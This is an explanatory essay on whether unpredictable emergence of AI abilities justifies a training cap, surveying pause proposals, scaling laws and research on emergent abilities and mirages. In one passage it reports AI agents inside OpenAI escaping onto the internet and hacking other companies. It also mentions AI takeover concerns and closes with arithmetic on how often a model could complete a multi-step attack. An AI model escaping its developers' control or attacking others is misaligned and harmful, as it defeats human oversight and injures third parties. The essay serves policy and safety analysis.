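# Does the unpredictable emergence of AI capabilities justify capping training now?

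## The argument for a cap and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training. A developer runs an enormous computation over a vast body of text to produce a model that can translate, write code or prove theorems. Developers have made each generation more capable largely by making this computation bigger or more efficient. A training cap would limit how far they may continue this. It could apply to the computation itself, to some measurement of the model, or to the research effort behind it.

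Supporters of a cap give several reasons for one, and one of them concerns prediction. On this view new abilities turn up unannounced as models grow, so nobody can say beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model. In steps:

1. At some level of capability, a model could cause a catastrophe or enable someone to cause one. This level is the danger threshold.
2. Nobody can forecast the abilities of the next, larger model from the models that already exist.
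3. Tests on the finished model may come too late, or may miss abilities that the model has.
4. So the next training run at the frontier, where developers build the most capable models of the day, could cross the danger threshold without warning.
5. So developers should stop training more powerful models now.

Most of the dispute is about steps 2 and 3. If developers could forecast abilities well, they could stop training safely below the threshold. If their tests were quick and reliable, they wouldn't need the forecast, because they could train the model, test it in isolation, and delete it if it failed. But tests can come too late, because a model can do harm before its release. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. The move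 from step 4 to step 5 also depends on how likely the bad outcome is and what would be lost by stopping.

### Who has argued this way

The best-known version of the argument for a cap is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

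The signatories called for a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The word "emergent" had become common the year before through studies of benchmark scores that jumped at certain model sizes, though the letter's notes cite none of them. The letter also gives propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilization as grounds for stepping back. Its central demand places the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Someone who accepts that rule needs only a weak form of step 2, which is that nobody has a forecast worth trusting.

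"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Nine days after the open letter, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also said it was not asking labs to halt all AI research or stop the use of systems already on the market. The labs did not pause, and OpenAI has since gone from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2.

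Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, which TIME published on March 29, 2023, contains versions of steps 2 and 4. Writing about the thresholds beyond human intelligence, he said that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", and that a lab might cross critical lines without noticing. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods became more efficient. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none but far too short for a safety problem that could well take thirty years or more to solve. But his main reason is a stronger belief that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would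 most likely kill everyone, and he uses unpredictability to explain why nobody can plan to stop just short of building one.

David Krueger makes the broadest version of the argument. Krueger is a former Cambridge professor who spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. His post on the forum LessWrong urges an immediate stop and compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff in fog. He allows that there may be no cliff, but says that if there is one, it could be anywhere. The regular trends that researchers have found in AI progress do not reassure him, because they are in metrics that do not measure what people care about, and because a new learning algorithm or a surge of AI-driven research could break them. He also makes a concession relevant to step 2. He writes that progress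 has repeatedly surprised people in the field, except at the leading companies, where the most vocal people have, if anything, expected too much too soon.

Some of the most urgent calls for a slowdown in late 2026 do not rely on step 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, because he thinks AI progress is fast enough to make a takeover by AI systems possible within six to twelve months. That is itself a fairly confident forecast. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that slowing down is already right because control of the models, security at the labs and society's preparation are all inadequate. Their argument does not require knowing where the danger threshold lies. So there could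 still be a case for a cap if the argument from unpredictability fails, and that argument has to be judged on its own evidence.

A training cap also differs from a ban on superintelligence, which *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. A cap stops training at a set value of some quantity, regardless of what a model trained past that point would be like, while a ban requires someone to judge which training runs would produce superintelligence.

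### Pretraining, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, over trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable.

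No step in this procedure specifies which abilities the model should learn. A model learns some arithmetic, for example, because arithmetic helps it predict text that contains sums. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness an intelligence that comes from this one simple and poorly understood process. The worry about prediction arises because developers choose the objective, the data and the size of the run, then find out afterwards what the model has learned.

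What they can measure throughout is the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct one, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(correct token, given the text before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens predicted. With invented probabilities for two models, the sum looks like this:

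| Text so far | Correct next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln *p* | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| **Loss (average)** | | | **2.23** | | **2.00** |

Model B predicts one word better, so its loss is lower. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this on real text because people do not write predictably enough. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorizing it. Loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Model A's perplexity is about 9.3, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among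 about nine equally likely tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Loss falls with compute along a regular curve, and the formula that researchers fit to it is a scaling law. In its simplest form:

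*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers estimate the constants *A* and α from small runs. If α is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above *E* by about 11%. A developer can use such a formula to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. But the constants hold only for a given method and given data. Better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute, which is why Yudkowsky wanted his ceiling to fall over time.

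Post-training is everything done to the model's parameters after pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a scaling law for pretraining loss would not have predicted the company's progress in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of that progress came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

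People want or fear a model for what it can do on downstream tasks, such as arithmetic, coding, and breaking into a computer network. A forecast of the model's loss does not by itself predict how well it will do these tasks. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem, and that a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 10% to giving them 90%. Its arithmetic has improved greatly, but its average loss has dropped by only about 0.0002. Abilities can therefore change suddenly while the loss curve stays smooth. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

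### Yudkowsky's remark on OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published a chart of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's own models, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) counts 13 models on it since GPT-3.5. The losses are low because code is repetitive. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that they gave the correct token a probability of roughly 37% and 40% (as a geometric average). According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. He hopes that developers will agree on common limits based partly on this measure.

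Yudkowsky replied, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would fall where on the chart's vertical axis. This is a more exact version of step 2 than any in the 2023 texts. It is about which abilities appear at which loss, so it would still be true if OpenAI had forecast every loss value on the chart to two decimal places. A forecaster in 2022 who knew the coming losses exactly would still have had to guess that research mathematics belonged at 0.76 rather than 0.85 or 0.6.

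But the absence of predictions doesn't establish step 2, which is about whether people can make them. Few people outside OpenAI could have made such a forecast, because the company had not published the scale, and someone inside may have tried without saying so. The missing predictions are still evidence for step 2, but weaker evidence than a record of serious attempts that failed.

### Four questions inside "unpredictable"

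Yudkowsky's sentence combines the questions of which abilities appear and at what scale. Writers on emergence often also ask how abruptly abilities appear, and the policy argument depends on whether anyone notices them in time. These four questions can have different answers, and the evidence for each is different.

Testing whether people can foresee which abilities will appear requires comparing dated, written forecasts with what models later did. Benchmark curves are little help, because a benchmark exists only for an ability that somebody has already thought of. Krueger worries mostly about the abilities that nobody has thought of. He writes that against a far better chess player, you know you will lose but not how, and he thinks the focus on obvious dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks draws attention away from risks that nobody has listed. Some well-known surprises are poor examples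 of unforeseen abilities. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation-state in its model Mythos. Hacking had been widely listed as a danger for years, so if Mythos was a surprise, it was because of when the ability appeared or how strong it was.

When an ability will appear and how strong it will be are questions about scale, and researchers can run controlled tests of their predictions. They fit a formula, called a downstream scaling law, to small models, use it to predict a larger model's score on some task, then train or test the larger model and compare. How accurate the formula has to be depends on how much compute increases from one model to the next. If a developer's next run uses three times the compute of the last, the developer cannot tell from a prediction that may be off by a factor of ten in compute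 whether the ability will arrive in that run or two runs later.

An ability can appear abruptly and still be predictable, just as water boils abruptly at a known temperature. It might go from useless to excellent within a narrow range of compute that a good formula could predict in advance. A skill can also improve steadily over several models and still surprise people because nobody was measuring it. Abruptness matters to the case for a cap because a sudden skill doesn't first appear in the weak, early forms that give warning of a gradual one. The evidence on abruptness comes from scores across model sizes, from copies of a model saved at intervals during training, and from mathematical models of learning. How abrupt a change looks also depends on whether it is plotted against time, loss or some other measure. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since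 early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so an ability that grows at an unchanged rate per unit of loss now grows about seven times faster per month.

Whether anyone notices a dangerous ability in time depends on people and procedures as well as on models. The relevant evidence is the record of what evaluators found before a release, how long that took, and what users or attackers found later. Much depends on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, extra computation or a little further training to draw out what a trained model can do. A model that fails a plain test may pass after a week of this work. Noticing "in time" may also mean noticing well before release. Krueger expects that a real stop would require a decision by the US government, then an agreement with China, then the consent of the rest of the world, and that each step would be slow. If he is right, finding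 a dangerous ability through testing a few weeks after training would be too late.

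## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and whether the scoring creates the jumps

The belief that AI abilities appear without warning comes largely from graphs that researchers published in 2022. Each one plots test scores against model size or training compute. As models grow, the score stays at zero, or at the level of guessing, and then rises steeply. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether the models' abilities changed suddenly or the scoring method made gradual progress look sudden.

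### The curves of 2022

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) observed that loss fell smoothly as models grew, while particular skills did not improve smoothly. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

The clearest example from Ganguli and colleagues is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion model scored 60%. A third example is much weaker, since the share of a Google model's programs that worked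 rose from 6% to 13% as its size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, which is a fast improvement but hardly a new ability. They warned that harmful abilities might emerge the same way, absent from small models and hard to anticipate.

Later that year Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of such cases and supplied the definition of emergence that most researchers still use, in which an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph, performance is close to random up to some critical scale and well above random after it. Their main examples come from five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A few of the entries in their list show the range of scales:

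| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
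| TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the last four rows, the model that first showed the ability was also the largest in its family, so the steep part of each curve is a line to a single final point. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold in both size and compute. Accuracy on three-digit addition may have jumped from 8% to 80% somewhere in that gap, or it may have climbed steadily, and the published curve would look the same either way. A curve with so few points can show that the ability was missing at one size and present at another, but not how abruptly it appeared in between.

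The Word in Context test is a better example of failed prediction, because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, and it scored well above chance. OpenAI's researchers knew GPT-3 extremely well, but they misjudged what it would take to do better on the test.

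Wei and colleagues also found that the scale at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored close to random, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, although it was smaller than both and trained with less compute. Better training data may explain this. An ability that one developer first sees at 10²³ FLOP may therefore appear in another developer's model at a fraction of that compute.

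Bowman (2023), who worked at New York University and Anthropic, wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a lab that trains a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but cannot be very confident which ones. Bowman based this partly on the 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by hundreds of researchers. As models grew, scores on some tasks rose gradually and on others abruptly, while some stayed level, fell or wavered.

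### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that a test that gives credit only for exact matches to the correct answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this remark into a mathematical model and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Their model starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose the average loss per token falls smoothly as a model gets larger. The probability *p* that the model gets one token right is *e*^(−loss), so *p* rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer is *k* tokens long and the test counts it as correct only if every token is right. If the errors are independent of one another, the probability of a correct answer is

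accuracy = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*k*

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability *p* of getting one token right | Expected number of wrong tokens out of 10 | Probability that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The largest improvement in this table, from 0.50 to 0.80, removes three of the five errors but raises exact-match accuracy only from about 0% to 11%. The much smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it by 49 percentage points. Someone who looks only at the right-hand column therefore sees a sudden jump in ability, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start.

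Multiple-choice tests distort progress in a different way. They usually give a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model goes from zero to full marks when the probability it assigns to the right one rises from 49% to 51%. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

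Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They began with GPT-3's arithmetic, the best-known case, and had four sizes of the model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked the answers right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, performance improved with each increase in size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models were right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*k* does, although they concede that errors in neighbouring tokens are not independent.

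Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, which scores models with many different metrics. If the jumps reflected real changes in the models, they should show up under most reasonable metrics. Of the 39 metrics that the test designers preferred, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. For several tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. They also pointed out that BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations, and a few would look emergent by luck.

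The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was an attempt to create sudden jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. The researchers took small networks whose performance on image tasks improved smoothly with size and scored them more harshly. One network compressed and reconstructed photographs. Its average error fell steadily as it got larger, but the number of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. Other networks recognized handwritten characters, and they too seemed to gain the skill suddenly when success required getting several characters right in a row. These results prove that a harsh score is enough to produce a jump, but not that harsh scores produced the jumps in language models.

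The GPT-3 figures suggest that scoring only partly explains the jump in arithmetic. Suppose that accuracy equals the probability the model gives to the whole correct answer. Then the total loss on the answer's tokens is −ln(0.08), or about 2.5, for the 13-billion-parameter model and −ln(0.80), or about 0.22, for the 175-billion one. This loss fell by more than 90% while compute rose about thirteenfold. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, the reducible part of the overall loss would have fallen by only about 12% over the same range. Some of this difference may again come from scoring, because a model that always outputs its most probable token can change its answer completely after a small shift in probability. But arithmetic very likely improved far faster in this range than text prediction in general. The *p*^*k* formula explains why the early part of the curve is flat, but not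 why *p* itself rose so quickly.

Schaeffer and colleagues say in their list of limitations that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Stanford HAI, their university's institute for AI research, went further in an article about the work, which has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The three tests don't support that prediction, because they all concern tasks that people had already chosen and models that already existed.

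### Rare successes that small tests miss

Schaeffer's group got nonzero scores from small models by asking more questions. Under any metric, a test with too few questions can miss a low success rate. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions. If it improved a hundredfold, to one success in 1,000, it would probably still score zero. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

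Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used a method called PassUntil to measure very low success rates. A model generates answers to a question until one passes an automatic check, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so a model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 scores 0.00005 instead of zero. The group trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that small models that appeared to have no ability were succeeding about once in 100,000 attempts and improving steadily with size.

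They could then fit a formula to the small models and predict a larger one. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a scaling law, the success rate for a model with *N* parameters should be

success rate = exp(−*c* × *N*^(−α))

where *c* and α are constants to estimate from the data. A graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* is then a straight line, which is easy to extend. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the group predicted that the 2.4-billion one would solve 5.987% of attempts at HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The measured rate was 5.990%.

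That prediction was very accurate, and probably somewhat lucky. For a second series of models, the same method predicted a HumanEval score of 4.40%, and the measured score was 4.28%. On a task of guessing films from emoji, it missed by about a fifth. The model whose performance Hu and colleagues predicted was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one they had fitted, a much smaller increase in size than the one from 13 to 175 billion parameters in GPT-3. Still, the result shows that performance on some apparently emergent tasks follows a regular trend, which can be found by measuring finely enough.

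Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up a deliberately unnatural pattern from a few examples. Five of these did not follow the formula. The points bent away from the straight line because larger models improved faster than the trend in smaller ones implied, which the researchers call "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question, so the researchers could not determine the shape of the curve.

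Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the acceleration can't come from tasks having several steps, as *p*^*k* would suggest. If each step separately follows the scaling formula, the success rate for the whole task improves quickly at first, as the easy steps get better, and then more slowly, because the hardest step limits it. In the curve they observed, improvement speeds up instead.

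They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the same task. One circuit might work slightly in small models and improve slowly with size, while another is useless in small models but improves fast. The small models' scores would then reflect only the first circuit, and the trend would change at the size where the second overtakes it. A curve based on this idea fits their data better than the standard formula, but it has more adjustable constants, and each task had only 20 questions. They call their own evidence for the explanation superficial. If they are right, even perfect measurements of small models would give the wrong forecast for some skills, because the mechanism that matters later contributes almost nothing to the early scores.

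PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and this hides any small amount of real skill. Some of the best-known jumps came from MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in China avoided the problem of having only a few model sizes by testing each model at many points in its training. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. This gave them roughly 60 to 70 copies per model, which they tested on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model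 size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a smaller model that had trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

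The group then repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous metrics, and the turning point remained. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that, but Du and colleagues explain that this doesn't support Schaeffer's side, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. On a question with four options, a model that gives each of them 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). A model that always puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02 if the right answers are spread evenly over the options. It can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by learning to spread its probabilities evenly. Before the turning point, the models in the experiment did no better than 0.75. Schaeffer's group had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps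 disappear, so some of the smooth progress they found may have reflected more even guessing rather than knowledge of the subject.

Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually after the turning point rather than leaping, so a developer who tested a model regularly during training would have seen the ability while it was still weak. The four benchmarks with the same threshold are also not fully independent, because they cover only two kinds of task in two languages. But the result counts against forecasts based on small models. The group trained another 28 models from scratch, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to random on these four benchmarks, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate.

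The 2.2 figure does not carry over to other models. Loss depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so 2.2 has no fixed relation to the 0.68 to 0.99 on OpenAI's chart, which was measured on the company's own code. Du and colleagues also say that larger models won't necessarily have further turning points, and they give no method for finding one before a model reaches it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), challenges Schaeffer's paper most directly by re-examining its graphs. To show that accuracy improves smoothly with model size when measured on a larger test, Schaeffer's group plotted it on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1% to 10% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. On some of the arithmetic tasks, accuracy goes from below 10% to nearly 100% between the second-largest model and the largest. Berti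 and colleagues suggest that this is a significant jump, and anyone who wants to use the model for arithmetic would agree. The jump might still be predictable, since a regular trend is as easy to extend on a logarithmic scale as on an ordinary one. But the graphs cover only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so neither side can show much about how regular the trend is.

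They also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic skill. The correct sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one wrong token, so it gets almost full marks for an answer that is off by 7,000. This complaint is fair, but it matters less for forecasting, because a poor measure of present skill could still be a good early sign of later skill.

Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff in Schaeffer's survey of BIG-Bench. The survey's "emergence score" is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical change from one size to the next. They say Schaeffer's group counted a case as emergent only if the score was above 100, and they think scores from 20 to 100 might qualify too. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5.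 Most people would call that a jump, but 8.5 is well below even the looser cutoff of 20. The emergence score seems to be a poor measure for families with only a few sizes, which weakens the finding that hardly any metrics show emergence. The result based on Wei's hand-made list does not depend on this score.

Berti and colleagues also cite a handful of tasks, including translation from French to English, on which Wei's group saw sharp rises even with partial credit. The metric may still have exaggerated the rise in translation scores. Translation quality is usually measured with BLEU, which compares sequences of words in the model's translation with those in a reference translation. Schaeffer's group showed in simulations that BLEU, too, can turn a small change in the error rate per token into a large change in the score.

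More recent experiments, also described in the survey, may reconcile the two sides. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only the random numbers used to start training. Near the critical size, the models split into two distinct groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. In a further experiment on MMLU questions, with 80 copies each of two somewhat larger models, the groups remained distinct under a continuous metric. If frontier models behave the same way, a curve with one training run per size could look sharp or smooth by luck, and the best possible forecast for a single run would be a probability. Nobody knows whether they do, because no developer can afford to train a frontier model 200 times.

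Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed the scores of 1,186 public models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. But Wei's group had already found that the threshold depends on the training data, and averaging over many model families with thresholds in different places would produce a gradual slope even if every family had an abrupt threshold. A developer therefore can't use these averages to rule out a jump in its own next model.

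Some researchers think the dispute over metrics misses the point. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence comes from how simple components work together in a complex system, as it does in physics or biology. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would call a new behaviour emergent only once an internal mechanism has been found to explain it. Berti and colleagues take the same view in their survey, and say that without such a mechanism the word describes only the observer's surprise. That may be a good reason for scientists to drop the word. But the argument for a training cap depends on that surprise, because a developer that fails to foresee a dangerous skill is in the same position whether or not the skill meets a scientific definition of emergence.

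### A Korean test in which errors add up

A benchmark from early 2025 seemed to show both a jump in scores and the reason for it. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote 100 questions that require several steps of reasoning about Korean customs. In half of them, the model has to work out a date. For example, somebody says on a national holiday in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model has to give the lunar calendar date three days after that birthday. This requires knowing when the holiday falls, understanding "the day before yesterday", doing the arithmetic and converting the result. In the other half, the model has to infer a person's zodiac sign from clues about age and forms of address.

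In the paper's test of 20 models, those trained with less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 45%. GPT-4o then marked each answer step by step and noted where it first went wrong. Trends from the weaker models predicted the stronger ones well at every step except the last. The paper offers the hypothesis that the jump may come from errors that accumulate over the steps, which is the *p*^*k* explanation applied to reasoning.

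Neither the threshold nor the explanation fits their own data well. They place the jump between two models, EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5-14B. By the formula they use, six operations per parameter per token, the Qwen model took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the stated threshold. More compute didn't reliably bring a higher score either. DeepSeek-V3 scored 23% with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the parameters it uses for each token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 12% with about ten times as much. Meta did not officially support Korean in that model, so the training data probably mattered more than scale here too.

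As for the accumulation of errors, the step-by-step results for the 50 date questions suggest something more specific:

| Model | Answers still correct before the last step | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 17 |
| o1 | 30 | 17 |

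Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are fairly close until the last step, the conversion to the lunar calendar, with 15 and 20 answers still correct. GPT-4o then completes 14 of its 20 and Qwen only 2 of its 15. Nearly the whole difference arises at this one step, which only some models could do. If errors were simply adding up, the better models would pull ahead a little at each step. The zodiac questions show no such break. The Qwen models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters each had 14 answers still correct before the last step, and finished with 6, 8 and 10 correct. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check each step before calling a jump a mirage. The ability to do a long task can seem to arrive suddenly because many steps each get slightly better, or because the model finally learns the one step it was missing, and a forecaster would have to watch for different things in the two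 cases.

### What the scoring settles for dangerous abilities

Schaeffer's group could replace a benchmark's all-or-nothing scoring with a metric that gives partial credit, but many of the harms that people fear from AI are themselves all-or-nothing. An intruder who gets through nine of a network's ten defences may still get none of the data, and a recipe for a pathogen fails if it contains one fatal mistake. Even if the jumps in benchmark scores are an artifact of the scoring, harms of this kind would arrive suddenly, because they require every step to succeed.

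The explanation does offer a way to see a jump coming. In the ten-token example, accuracy is still only 11% when *p* reaches 0.80, but anyone tracking *p* would already have seen it rise from 0.50. Similarly, evaluators could divide an attack into steps and measure how often a model completes each one. The mirage argument therefore weakens the case for a cap when somebody has identified a danger and knows how to divide it into steps, because the warning signs exist and developers can look for them.

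How much warning per-step scores give depends on how accurately they can be used to predict success on the whole task. Take an attack with 100 steps, all of which have to succeed. If the model is estimated to fail at 1% of steps, it should complete the attack 37% of the time. If the true failure rate is 2%, it succeeds 13% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, it succeeds 61% of the time, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two can make an attack that usually works look like one that usually fails.

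The formula also assumes that a single mistake is fatal, but real attackers can often try again. Suppose a model succeeds at each step of a 20-step attack 90% of the time. With one attempt per step, it completes the attack 12% of the time. If the same model notices its failures and gets a second attempt at each step, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and completes the attack 82% of the time. Anyone who used the simple formula to predict when models would become dangerous would have predicted it several model generations too late.

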